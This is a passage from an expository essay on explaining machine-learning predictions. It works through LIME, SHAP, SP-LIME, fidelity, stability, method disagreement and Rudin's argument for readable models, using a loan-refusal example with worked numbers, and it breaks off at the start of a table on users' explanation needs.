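*g*(*z*′) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*′₁ + *w*₂*z*′₂ + …

The amounts *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the explanation. If *w*₁ belongs to the unpaid debt and is large and positive, then the debt pushed the model towards refusal. To find these amounts, LIME measures how badly a candidate formula matches the model, using a weighted squared loss:

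*L*(*f*, *g*, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

For each copy, LIME takes the difference between the model's output and the formula's, squares it so that positive and negative differences don't cancel out, and multiplies it by the copy's weight. It then adds up the results for all the copies. A formula can score well even if it is very inaccurate for distant copies, as long as it closely matches the model near the original.

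To keep the formula short enough to read, LIME adds a second quantity, Ω(*g*), that penalises complexity. The full objective is

ξ(*x*) = argmin over *g* in *G* of [ *L*(*f*, *g*, πₓ) + Ω(*g*) ]

*G* is the set of formulas LIME may choose from, "argmin" means the one that makes the bracket as small as possible, and ξ(*x*) is the resulting explanation of *x*. Ribeiro and colleagues define Ω as zero if the formula uses at most *K* parts and infinite if it uses more. This trades fidelity against simplicity only in a limited sense, because whoever sets *K* decides beforehand how simple the formula must be, and LIME then finds the best match within that limit.

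Checking every possible set of parts would take far too long, since a text with 200 different words contains more than 20 quadrillion sets of ten. LIME instead uses the Lasso, a kind of regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. It gradually reduces the penalty until *K* parts have non-zero weights, then fits those *K* again by ordinary weighted least squares.

### The loan applicant's explanation

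Suppose the bank's model responds to only two facts on the woman's record, the unpaid debt and the recent house move. The refusal probability is 0.9 with both on record, 0.3 if only one is removed, and 0.1 if both are removed. There are only four possible files, so LIME can try them all. The proximity weights below are round numbers for illustration.

| Debt on record | House move on record | Model's output | Proximity weight | Formula fitted with these weights | Formula fitted with equal weights |
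|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Yes | No | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| No | Yes | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| No | No | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.17 | 0.00 |

With the proximity weights, the best formula is *g* = −0.167 + 0.52 × debt + 0.52 × move, where "debt" and "move" are 1 if the fact is on record and 0 if it isn't. With equal weights, it is *g* = 0 + 0.40 × debt + 0.40 × move.

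Both formulas describe the same model, but they give the debt different importance because its effect depends on what else is in the file. Removing the debt from the woman's actual record lowers the probability by 0.6, from 0.9 to 0.3, but removing it from the record of someone who hasn't moved house lowers it by only 0.2, from 0.3 to 0.1. The equal-weights formula gives 0.40, halfway between the two. The proximity-weighted formula gives 0.52, which is closer to 0.6, because it puts more weight on files like hers. If the weight on the emptied file fell to zero, the result would be exactly 0.6.

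LIME's explanations are local, meaning that they depend on the record of the customer whose prediction is being explained. If LIME explained the same model's prediction for a customer with neither mark on his record, using the same method with the weights reversed, it would give each fact a value of 0.28.

The difference could matter to the applicant if the bank refuses anyone above 0.38. The equal-weights formula predicts that clearing the debt would leave her at 0.40, so the bank would refuse her again. The local formula predicts 0.35 and the model itself gives 0.3, so she would get the loan.

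The formula gives −0.17 for the emptied file, which can't be a probability. This is a minor fault, since LIME doesn't try to be accurate so far from the original. A more serious fault is that the explanation hides how the two facts interact. Someone who read "debt 0.52, house move 0.52" would reasonably conclude that each counts separately, but most of the effect comes from having both. No linear formula in these two facts could express that. The fit still looks excellent by the usual measure, accounting for about 95% of the weighted variation in the model's outputs.

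The limit *K* can conceal even more. If the bank set *K* to 1, LIME would have to drop one of the two facts, and because the model treats them identically, its outputs give no basis for choosing which. The remaining fact would get a weight of 0.43, and the formula would give the woman 0.70 instead of 0.9. If LIME kept the debt, she would hear a reasonable-sounding reason for her refusal, and the explanation would not reveal that the bank penalises people for moving house.

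### How wide the neighbourhood should be

The proximity weights in the example were invented, but LIME's own weights depend on a kernel width that is nearly as arbitrary. For tables, the software sets this width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. With two columns, and distance measured on the ones and zeros, the formula above would give weights of about 0.41 for the files with one fact removed and 0.17 for the emptied file. The debt's contribution would then be 0.48 instead of 0.52.

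Molnar finds no good justification for the 0.75 in LIME's default kernel width. In an example with a single feature, he shows that changing the width can turn the feature's apparent effect from negative to positive. He considers the choice of width the biggest problem with LIME and recommends trying several widths to see whether the explanations make sense. This advice is hard to follow, because users who need an explanation probably can't judge whether it makes sense.

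Garreau and von Luxburg analyzed mathematically how the width affects LIME's explanations when the model is linear, which should be the easiest case. Reassuringly, the weights are proportional to the model's true sensitivities, so LIME doesn't show effects for irrelevant features. In one test, the model computed 10*x*₁ − 10*x*₂ and ignored the other eight features. With a width of 1, LIME correctly gave those eight weights close to zero. But it gave the two real ones weights of about 11.4 and −4.1, even though the model is equally sensitive to both. When the width was changed to 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation. They conclude that people shouldn't read too much into the size of the weights, although LIME uses size to rank its reasons.

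Making the neighbourhood as small as possible doesn't solve this. If only near-identical copies count, they all have the same string of ones, which leaves no differences to fit the formula to. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel et al. (2022) call this the paradox of small bandwidth. On a wine dataset, a width of 0.1 reduced all of LIME's weights to zero.

Some researchers have replaced the linear formula with something more flexible. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports that a non-linear version matches the model more closely than LIME does at the default width, on diabetes and wine data. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) also aims for a closer match but needs more computing. A curved formula could capture the interaction between the debt and the house move, but might be harder for the applicant to read. It is hard to say how much progress LIME's many variants represent. Knab and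 colleagues found that half had no public code and that researchers often compared a new variant only with the original.

### A comparison with SHAP

The main alternative to LIME is SHAP. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on the Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Each player's share is the average amount that player adds on joining, taken over every order in which the players could have joined.

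For the loan applicant, the players are the debt and the house move. The starting point is the file with neither, for which the model's output is 0.1. Adding the debt raises the output by 0.2 if it is added first and by 0.6 if it is added after the house move, an average of 0.4. The house move also gets 0.4. The total is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.9, which is exactly the model's output for the full file, while LIME's formula gave 0.87.

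Lundberg and Lee call this exact match local accuracy. They also want consistency, meaning that a feature's share should not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive explanation that has both properties and gives missing features no credit. LIME as published lacks local accuracy, consistency or both.

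The two methods are otherwise close relatives. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it has no complexity penalty and gives a copy with *s* of its *M* parts present the weight

(*M* − 1) / [ C(*M*, *s*) · *s* · (*M* − *s*) ]

where C(*M*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* parts from *M*. For the loan files this is 0.5 when one fact is present. It is infinite when both or neither are, which forces the formula to match the model exactly at those two points. So the emptied file, which counts least in LIME, is one of the two that count most in SHAP. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of such methods, describes locality as a modelling assumption about which altered cases should stand in for nearby alternatives.

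SHAP's theorems don't show that it is better than LIME. Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide up the credit for simple outcomes, and the most common answers agreed more with SHAP than with LIME. But only 30 people answered one problem and 52 the other, and people may not be able to use the division they find natural. SHAP explains how the model got from 0.1 to 0.9, while the applicant probably wants to know what would happen if she paid her debt. The model's output would fall by 0.6, and LIME's 0.52 is closer to that than SHAP's 0.40. With other widths or other models, SHAP could be closer. The next section covers how often such methods disagree.

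### Choosing examples that represent the whole model

An auditor who wants to know how the bank's model behaves in general could read LIME's explanations of many cases, but she has limited time, and a random selection might repeat the same explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues developed SP-LIME to pick a small, varied set of cases for her to read. "SP" stands for "submodular pick". "Submodular" is the mathematical term for diminishing returns, which here means that each extra case adds less if it overlaps with those already chosen.

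SP-LIME first runs LIME on every available case and puts the results in a table *W*, with a row for each case and a column for each feature. The entry *W*ᵢⱼ is the size of feature *j*'s weight in the explanation of case *i*, ignoring plus and minus signs. It then scores each feature's overall importance as

*I*ⱼ = √(Σᵢ *W*ᵢⱼ)

so that a feature that helps to explain many cases scores highly. The coverage of a set of cases is the total importance of all the features that appear in at least one of their explanations. A feature counts once, however many times it appears.

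Here is a small example with five applicants, in which every weight is either 1 or 0.

| Applicant | Debt | Income | House move | Loan size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Importance | 2.00 | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

Suppose the auditor has time for two cases. SP-LIME first picks the case with the highest coverage. Applicants 1, 2 and 3 tie at 3.73, so it picks applicant 1. Applicants 2 and 3 would now add nothing. Applicant 4 would add 1.41 for the house move, and applicant 5 would add 2.41 for the house move and the loan size, so SP-LIME picks applicant 5. Together, the two cases show the auditor all four features.

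This rule is greedy, meaning it always takes the best next case and never removes one it has already taken. Finding the best set is impractical for large collections, but mathematicians have proved that the greedy rule reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

SP-LIME could easily miss a rare fault. If the bank's model penalised house moves in only three cases out of 10,000, that feature would have a low importance score, and an auditor who read ten cases might never see the fault. The method also inherits any errors in the individual explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues had no version for photographs, because a patch in one picture doesn't correspond to a patch in another.

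### The experiments of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME more thoroughly than was usual for explanation methods at the time. Their first experiment checked whether LIME finds the features that a model really uses. They trained decision trees and simple linear classifiers to tell positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs. They limited each model to at most ten words per review, so they could look up the words behind each prediction. LIME's ten-word explanations included over 90% of those words on average, for both types of model and both sets of reviews.

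This shows that LIME can find the right words if a model uses only a few. It's weaker evidence about a large neural network, for which nobody has a list of right answers. The score also depends only on whether a word appears in the explanation, so LIME could have ranked the words badly and still scored over 90%.

Other experiments used simulated users, programs that followed fixed rules. In one, the researchers added ten meaningless features to the data. These were twice as common in one class as in the other in the training and validation data, but equally common in both classes in the final test data. The researchers then produced pairs of classifiers whose accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points on the validation data and by at least 5 on the final test. The simulated user distrusted any meaningless feature that appeared in an explanation and chose the classifier that relied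 less on such features. It chose the better classifier most often when SP-LIME selected the cases. However, the program already knew which features were meaningless, and working that out is the hardest part of the task for a real user.

The experiments with people again used the online messages about Christianity and atheism. The researchers trained one classifier on the original messages, which included giveaway words such as "Posting", and another on a version with many of these words removed. To test how well both classifiers worked on text from elsewhere, they collected 819 web pages on each subject.

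| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone relying on the usual test would choose the original classifier, even though it was barely better than chance on the new pages. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion and showed them both classifiers' explanations of six messages. Each explanation contained up to six words. The workers had to say which classifier would do better in the real world. Four groups of 100 workers covered every combination of explanation method (LIME or a simpler one) and message selection (random or by SP-LIME's rule). Most workers in every group chose correctly, and those who saw LIME's explanations of messages selected by SP-LIME's rule did best.

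The experiment shows that LIME was better than the simpler method. It doesn't show how much the workers could have learned from the messages alone, because no group saw the messages without explanations.

In a second task, crowd workers tried to repair the original classifier. Ten people each read explanations of ten messages and marked the words they thought the classifier should ignore. The researchers retrained it without those words, producing ten new classifiers, and showed each one to five more people. After a third round they had 250 classifiers. The workers knew nothing about machine learning and never saw the web pages used for testing, but average accuracy on those pages rose. With SP-LIME's selection of messages, the workers removed about 200 words along each path through the three rounds, compared with 157 with a random selection, and the classifiers improved more. Each round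 took a person under four minutes.

This is probably the most practical result in the paper, because success meant a better classifier, not a good opinion of the explanations. But the task suited LIME, because the faults were single words and anyone could see that "Posting" has nothing to do with God. A loan officer would find it harder to decide whether "time at current address" is a legitimate reason to refuse someone a loan.

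### The husky and the wolf

In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They used only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf was in front of snow and no husky was. On another 60 photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had all taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten pictures with the classifier's answers. Eight were correct, but the classifier had mistaken a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which showed the patches that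 had most influenced the classifier, and answered the same questions again. Three independent judges read the students' answers to see who had mentioned snow or the background.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The changes are large, but there was no control group. Every student looked at the pictures and answered the same questions twice, and being asked again may have made them think they had missed something the first time. Some might have noticed the snow on a second look without LIME. A second group that saw the pictures twice with no explanations would have shown how many students notice the snow on their own.

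Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) later ran a similar test with better controls in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Their 242 participants studied a biased husky and wolf classifier, then predicted its answers on new pictures. By the last of three sessions, people who had seen no explanations predicted 63% of the answers correctly. People who had seen Grad-CAM heat maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influence the network's answer, got 84%. A third group saw maps unrelated to the classifier and got 61%, so the benefit didn't come just from having something extra to look at. This supports the conclusion of the 2016 study, although Colin and colleagues didn't test LIME.

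A problem that is harder to fix is that Ribeiro and colleagues knew about both faults in advance. They planted the snow, and they chose the collection of messages because they knew it already contained the giveaway words. Both faults were also easy to recognise once an explanation showed them. A real developer doesn't know whether there is a fault or what it would look like.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested that situation, again with methods other than LIME. They planted misleading signals in pictures and asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend various dog-breed classifiers. Only some participants were warned that there might be misleading signals. Among the rest, the median rating for a faulty classifier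 was 4 without explanations and 3, the midpoint of the scale, with any of the three kinds of explanation. Even among those who were warned, only one kind of explanation lowered the median to 2, and that kind requires someone to name the suspicious feature first and then test for it.

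## Whether an explanation describes the model truly

People can overlook a fault that a true explanation shows them, and they can also believe a false explanation. The loan applicant can't tell whether the reasons she hears are the ones that determined the model's decision. The second of the five claims is that explanations can give the actual reasons for a model's decision, and researchers can test this claim without recruiting users.

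### What fidelity is

Fidelity, which many researchers call faithfulness, is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) uses three symbols that help separate fidelity from accuracy. The true answer, such as the decision a loan officer would have made, is *y*. The system's prediction is *ŷ*, and the prediction someone would get by applying the explanation as a rule to the same input is *ỹ*. Accuracy is the match between *ŷ* and *y*, and fidelity is the match between *ỹ* and *ŷ*. A faithful explanation of a bad model therefore contains bad reasons, like the word "Posting" in the classifier of messages about religion.

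Plausibility, meaning how convincing people find an explanation, is also different from fidelity. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a program that highlights parts of a text to explain a model's answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this program because the highlighted punctuation would warn them of mistakes. But all the explanations are false, since the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should not measure fidelity by asking people to judge explanations, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model.

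It is easy to confuse an explanation that matches expert judgment with one that describes the model truly. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a 2022 benchmark in which seven methods for highlighting parts of chest X-rays all did significantly worse than radiologists. That matters to a doctor who wants help finding disease, but it isn't good evidence that the highlights misrepresent the model. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) mentions a network that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on some X-rays to indicate the type of machine. A faithful explanation of that network would highlight the word and score badly against a radiologist's marks.

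An explanation can also be faithful to one case without being faithful to the model as a whole. Ribeiro and colleagues write that global fidelity would imply local fidelity, but this is true only if the global match is perfect. A simple rule could match the bank's model for 95% of customers and still be wrong about this woman.

### Testing the applicant's explanation

Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose a test that only requires running the model. An explanation is locally faithful if its predictions match the system's for the original input and for slightly changed versions of it. They call the aim counterfactual faithfulness. If a bank tells someone that it refused her because of her income, she can reasonably expect a different answer when her income rises.

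Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose refusal probability is above 0.5. The table shows the test results for two formulas. The first is the one LIME fitted to the applicant's case. The second is the one LIME would have produced if the bank had allowed only one fact and LIME had kept the applicant's debt as that fact.

| Facts on record | Model | LIME, two facts | LIME, debt only |
|---|---|---|---|
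| Debt and house move | 0.90, refuse | 0.87, refuse | 0.70, refuse |
| Debt | 0.30, grant | 0.35, grant | 0.70, refuse |
| House move | 0.30, grant | 0.35, grant | 0.27, grant |
| Neither | 0.10, grant | −0.17, grant | 0.27, grant |

The two-fact formula passes because it gives the same decision as the model for all four files, even though none of its probabilities is right. The debt-only formula fails because it predicts a refusal for a customer who has a debt but hasn't moved house, and the model would grant that loan.

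The result depends on the cut-off. If the bank refused anyone above 0.32, the two-fact formula would be wrong about both of the middle files, although neither the formula nor the model had changed. The result also depends on what counts as a small change, which Doshi-Velez and colleagues leave open. The test is demanding only if some of the changes reverse the model's decision, because otherwise the useless rule "refuse everyone" would pass.

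With a cut-off of 0.5, the applicant can infer that the same model would have granted her the loan without the debt, or without the house move, if everything else had been the same. She can't infer that a debt is enough to get someone refused, and she shouldn't take the debt's weight of 0.52 as exact. She also can't count on getting a loan next year, because by then the bank may have retrained the model or her income may have fallen. The explanation doesn't show that the bank is right to hold a debt or a house move against her.

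Checking altered cases matters because an explanation can match a model's predictions while using different factors. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether people will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear formula that included race, and alleged that the tool depended on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a formula could use race to approximate a model that never uses it. Someone with access to COMPAS could change one fact at a time and see which facts affect the score, but the tool is proprietary.

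### Similar cases with different explanations

LIME chooses its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same applicant can produce different formulas. Ribeiro and colleagues thought their method was fairly robust to this noise, but *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) describes LIME as unstable by design, because a feature's weight can differ in size or even in sign from one run to the next. Using more copies should reduce this problem, but it doesn't help with choosing the kernel width.

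Two nearly identical inputs can also get different explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured this with the ratio

*L*(*x*) = max over nearby *x*′ of ‖*e*(*x*) − *e*(*x*′)‖ / ‖*x* − *x*′‖

where *e*(*x*) is the list of weights in the explanation of *x*, and the double bars measure distance. If two loan files are 0.1 apart and their explanations are 2 apart, the ratio is 20. For each case, a computer searched for the neighbour that gave the highest ratio.

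LIME and SHAP were fairly stable when they explained a linear model, but their explanations of a neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. Adding random noise to pictures of handwritten digits barely changed the classifier's probabilities, but it dramatically changed some of the explanations, including LIME's. In two almost identical versions of a photograph of a dog, the network gave "bull mastiff" probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output, were very different.

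Doshi-Velez and colleagues were optimistic about explaining single decisions, partly because engineers already train models so that tiny changes to an input don't cause large changes in the output. The dog photograph shows that a stable output doesn't guarantee a stable explanation, but it came from a deliberate search for the worst case, so it doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary inputs. The result with the digits is more worrying because the noise was random.

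Some of the instability comes from the model and some from the explanation method's settings. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proves that models whose outputs change smoothly allow more stable explanations. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the ratio for one version of LIME is at most *M*/(2σ), where *M* is the model's steepest slope and σ is the width of the neighbourhood from which the method draws its copies. Halving the width doubles this limit, so a more local explanation may also be less stable.

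A stable explanation can still be unfaithful to the model, though. One that gave income as the reason for every refusal would be perfectly stable, even if the model relied on other factors. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared three methods on simple models for which the researchers could work out the right answer. LIME appeared to be the least stable of the three but was the most accurate by two measures. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola themselves ask whether an explanation should be stable if the model isn't. An engineer looking for faults would want to see that a model relies on background noise in some pictures and not in others. A loan applicant has more reason to want stability, because advice that holds only for her exact file is of little use to her.

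### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

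The interviewees mostly cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, so the researchers turned these into scores. Suppose one method's top three features are debt, house move and income, and another's are debt, income and loan size. They share two features out of three, so their feature agreement is 0.67. Only debt has the same position in both lists, so their rank agreement is 0.33.

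The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. Agreement varied a lot:

- For a neural network that used seven facts about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants.
- Disagreement was generally worse for credit data with twenty features. For news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1.
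- For photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Two other methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

In a separate study, about 25 academics and industry practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

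These figures are from 2022, but more recent work treats the problem as unsolved. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection from radar images, stresses that a single method can give conflicting explanations when its settings change. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that every method makes assumptions, and that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to how methods handle features that interact or depend on each other, and looks for groups of cases where explanations agree. *XALIGN* (2026) suggests treating disagreement as a source of insight into the model.

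Explanation methods can reasonably disagree when nobody has said what the explanation is for. SHAP and LIME can give a loan applicant's debt different weights, and both are right by their own definitions. But if the applicant asks what the model would decide if she had no debt, there is one correct answer, and the bank can find it by running the model once with the debt set to zero. Agreement between methods doesn't prove much about whether an explanation is correct either, because the methods may share an assumption that is wrong for the case.

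An explanation can depend on the choice of model as well as the choice of explanation method. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, used SHAP to compare models that made identical predictions. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets, the rank correlation between the two models' explanations was below 0.5. Explanations mostly agreed when the models were of the same type, and the conflicts were largely between different types, such as decision trees and linear models.

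This could happen at the bank. Suppose a second model gives 0.9 for a customer with both marks, 0.45 for the debt alone, 0.2 for the house move alone and 0.1 for neither. With a cut-off of 0.5, it makes the same decisions as the first model for all four files, but SHAP gives the debt 0.525 and the house move 0.275, instead of 0.40 each. Both explanations are true of their own models, so this kind of conflict is not a failure of fidelity. However, the applicant's reasons depend on which model the bank happened to pick. More generally, a model's owner can influence what explanations show.

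### Saliency maps that ignore the model

If an explanation describes a model, it should change when the model does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a shoe might have the label "shirt", and trained a new network on the shuffled data. This network memorised the labels of its training pictures but could only guess the labels of new ones.

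Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same maps however many layers the researchers randomised. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model. They had seemed convincing because people expect a bird classifier to rely on the bird's outline. Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM, which later helped people predict the biased husky classifier's behaviour, passed both tests.

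Other methods gave mixed results. After the researchers randomised several layers, the bird was still visible in the Integrated Gradients map. The map's positive and negative values had been scrambled, but someone who only glanced at it would have missed this.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of the result, arguing that the outcome depends on the task because the main object in an ordinary photograph is prominent whatever the network has learned. When the researchers built pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed the test. So failing the original test doesn't prove that a method is useless for every task. Passing is also weak evidence that a method is accurate, since its maps could change with the model and still misrepresent it.

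Researchers still use these checks. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites them in arguing that any check on an explanation must be able to prove the explanation wrong.

### Rudin's case for readable models

To avoid these problems, Rudin proposes using readable models whenever the stakes are high. The argument has four premises, some stronger than others.

Rudin objects that explanations of black boxes are unfaithful, since a perfect explanation would leave no need for the black box, a point Afroogh and colleagues later repeated. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time and people can't tell when it is wrong, they can't trust it. This is a good objection to a simple model meant to stand in for a complex one everywhere. But a statement about one case, such as that the applicant would have scored 0.3 without the debt, can be exactly true without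 replacing the model. Anyone who can run the model can also check individual explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that perfect fidelity is probably unattainable, and want researchers to measure when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful.

*Even accurate explanations leave out too much.* Rudin shows two nearly identical saliency maps for a picture of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, compare a saliency map to an estate agent who says that a price depends on the roof and the back garden but not how. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in a different paper with the same title, would accept this but expect less of an explanation. They see explanation methods as diagnostic tools, like an X-ray, which can reveal a broken bone but not a patient's general health. By that standard,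 a saliency map succeeds if it shows that a wolf classifier relies on snow.

*Black boxes are hard to use properly.* COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). With five inputs, the figure is about 5%. A judge also has to know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many don't. These are serious problems, but a readable model with 130 inputs would suffer just as badly from typing errors. Rudin even says that COMPAS would probably be readable if its owner published it.

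*Readable models are usually just as accurate.* The argument depends on this premise, because few people would choose a black box that had no advantage. Rudin's best-known example is a list of three rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid. The algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and being able to interpret the results helped the team find and fix mistakes in the data.

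Rudin also argues from theory that a limited amount of data usually fits many different models about equally well, and that if this set of good models is large, it probably includes a simple one. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that a given problem has a good simple model, or that anyone can find it.

In 2021 Rudin and colleagues wrote that neural networks generally have no advantage in accuracy on tabular data, meaning tables of meaningful facts like the bank's. That is now out of date. TabPFN is a neural network that its developers trained in advance on many artificial tables. *TabPFN* (2025), a paper that explains the system to statisticians, quotes the developers' finding that it beat all previous methods "by a wide margin" on tables of up to 10,000 rows. TabPFN is also a black box, as *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) points out.

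The margin may be small in practice. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports a score of 0.872 for the second version of TabPFN and 0.851 for a random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so the difference is about two pairs in a hundred. A random forest isn't readable either, and a single decision tree did worse. But Rudin objects to comparing modern neural networks with trees from decades-old algorithms, and newer algorithms can find better trees. On one standard puzzle dataset, a 1984 algorithm produced a tree with 16 endpoints and 69% test accuracy, while a 2020 algorithm produced one with 9 endpoints and 73%.

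A bank can't tell from general benchmarks whether a readable model would be as accurate as its black box. It has to build the best readable model it can and compare the two on its own data. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A stricter proposal would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. The reporting requirement seems easier to defend, because it would produce the evidence that both sides of the debate lack.

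Rudin's argument is harder to make for images and text, because a rule about single pixels means nothing to a reader and, as Rudin and colleagues accept, neural networks do best on such data. Their alternative is a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. Rudin says these networks are about as accurate as the ones they were derived from. But they are only partly readable, because they also learn their own measure of similarity, and a viewer may not know why two patches count as alike.

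Jacovi and Goldberg warn that researchers must test the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" as they would any other claim. For example, later studies cast doubt on the once common belief that attention, a mechanism by which language models give some words more weight than others, directly shows what a model relies on. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) tests such a claim by running the randomisation test on an image classifier designed to be readable, and the classifier's maps did change. Nobody has a readable substitute for a general-purpose language model, so the choice Rudin offers isn't yet available for those systems.

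A model can also be readable in principle but too large to follow. Rudin says that older algorithms may use 200 conditions where 5 would be just as accurate, and wants algorithms that search for the shortest accurate model. This search is difficult, and in 2021 the best methods could handle only thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no features in about ten minutes, which is a small dataset for a bank. Rudin also notes that a large model can still give short explanations. If the bank used a list of 500 rules, the applicant would need to see only the part that applied to her, and that part would be exactly what the model computed. But an auditor who wanted to know whether the bank penalised people for moving house would have to read all 500 rules.

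## Mental models and how to measure them

An explanation can describe the bank's model with complete accuracy and still leave a loan officer with the wrong idea of how the model behaves. The third of the five claims is that people who receive an explanation understand the model better. To test this claim, researchers have to find out what people believe about the model, which is harder than checking an explanation against the model's outputs.

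In psychology, a mental model is a person's understanding of an event, a process or a system. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) applies the term to a user's understanding of an AI system. The updated version, *Measures for explainable AI*, also includes the user's understanding of their task, goals and situation. A loan officer's mental model therefore includes her beliefs about what the 0.9 stands for, which customers the software tends to misjudge, and what her manager expects her to do when she disagrees with it.

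A user model, unlike a mental model, is a computer's model of what a person knows, believes or wants. For example, a tutoring program might record in its user model that a student can add fractions but can't divide them, and choose the next exercise accordingly. The student's own idea of how the program chooses exercises is part of her mental model.

Mental models are rarely complete or consistent, and people tend to protect them. Psychologists call one form of protection a knowledge shield, an argument that lets someone keep an oversimplified belief. For example, a loan officer might think the bank's model refuses everyone with an unpaid debt. If the model then grants a loan to someone who has one, she may keep her belief despite this evidence by deciding that the debt must have been too small to count.

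### Explanation as an interaction

Hoffman and colleagues argue that no statement is an explanation in itself. Whether it explains anything depends on what the listener needs, already knows and is trying to do, so they describe explanation as an interaction. For example, "The debt contributed 0.52" may explain the refusal to the engineer who set up LIME, but not to a customer who takes 0.52 for an amount of money.

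They list ten questions that can make someone want an explanation, and the goal behind each.

| Question | What the user is after |
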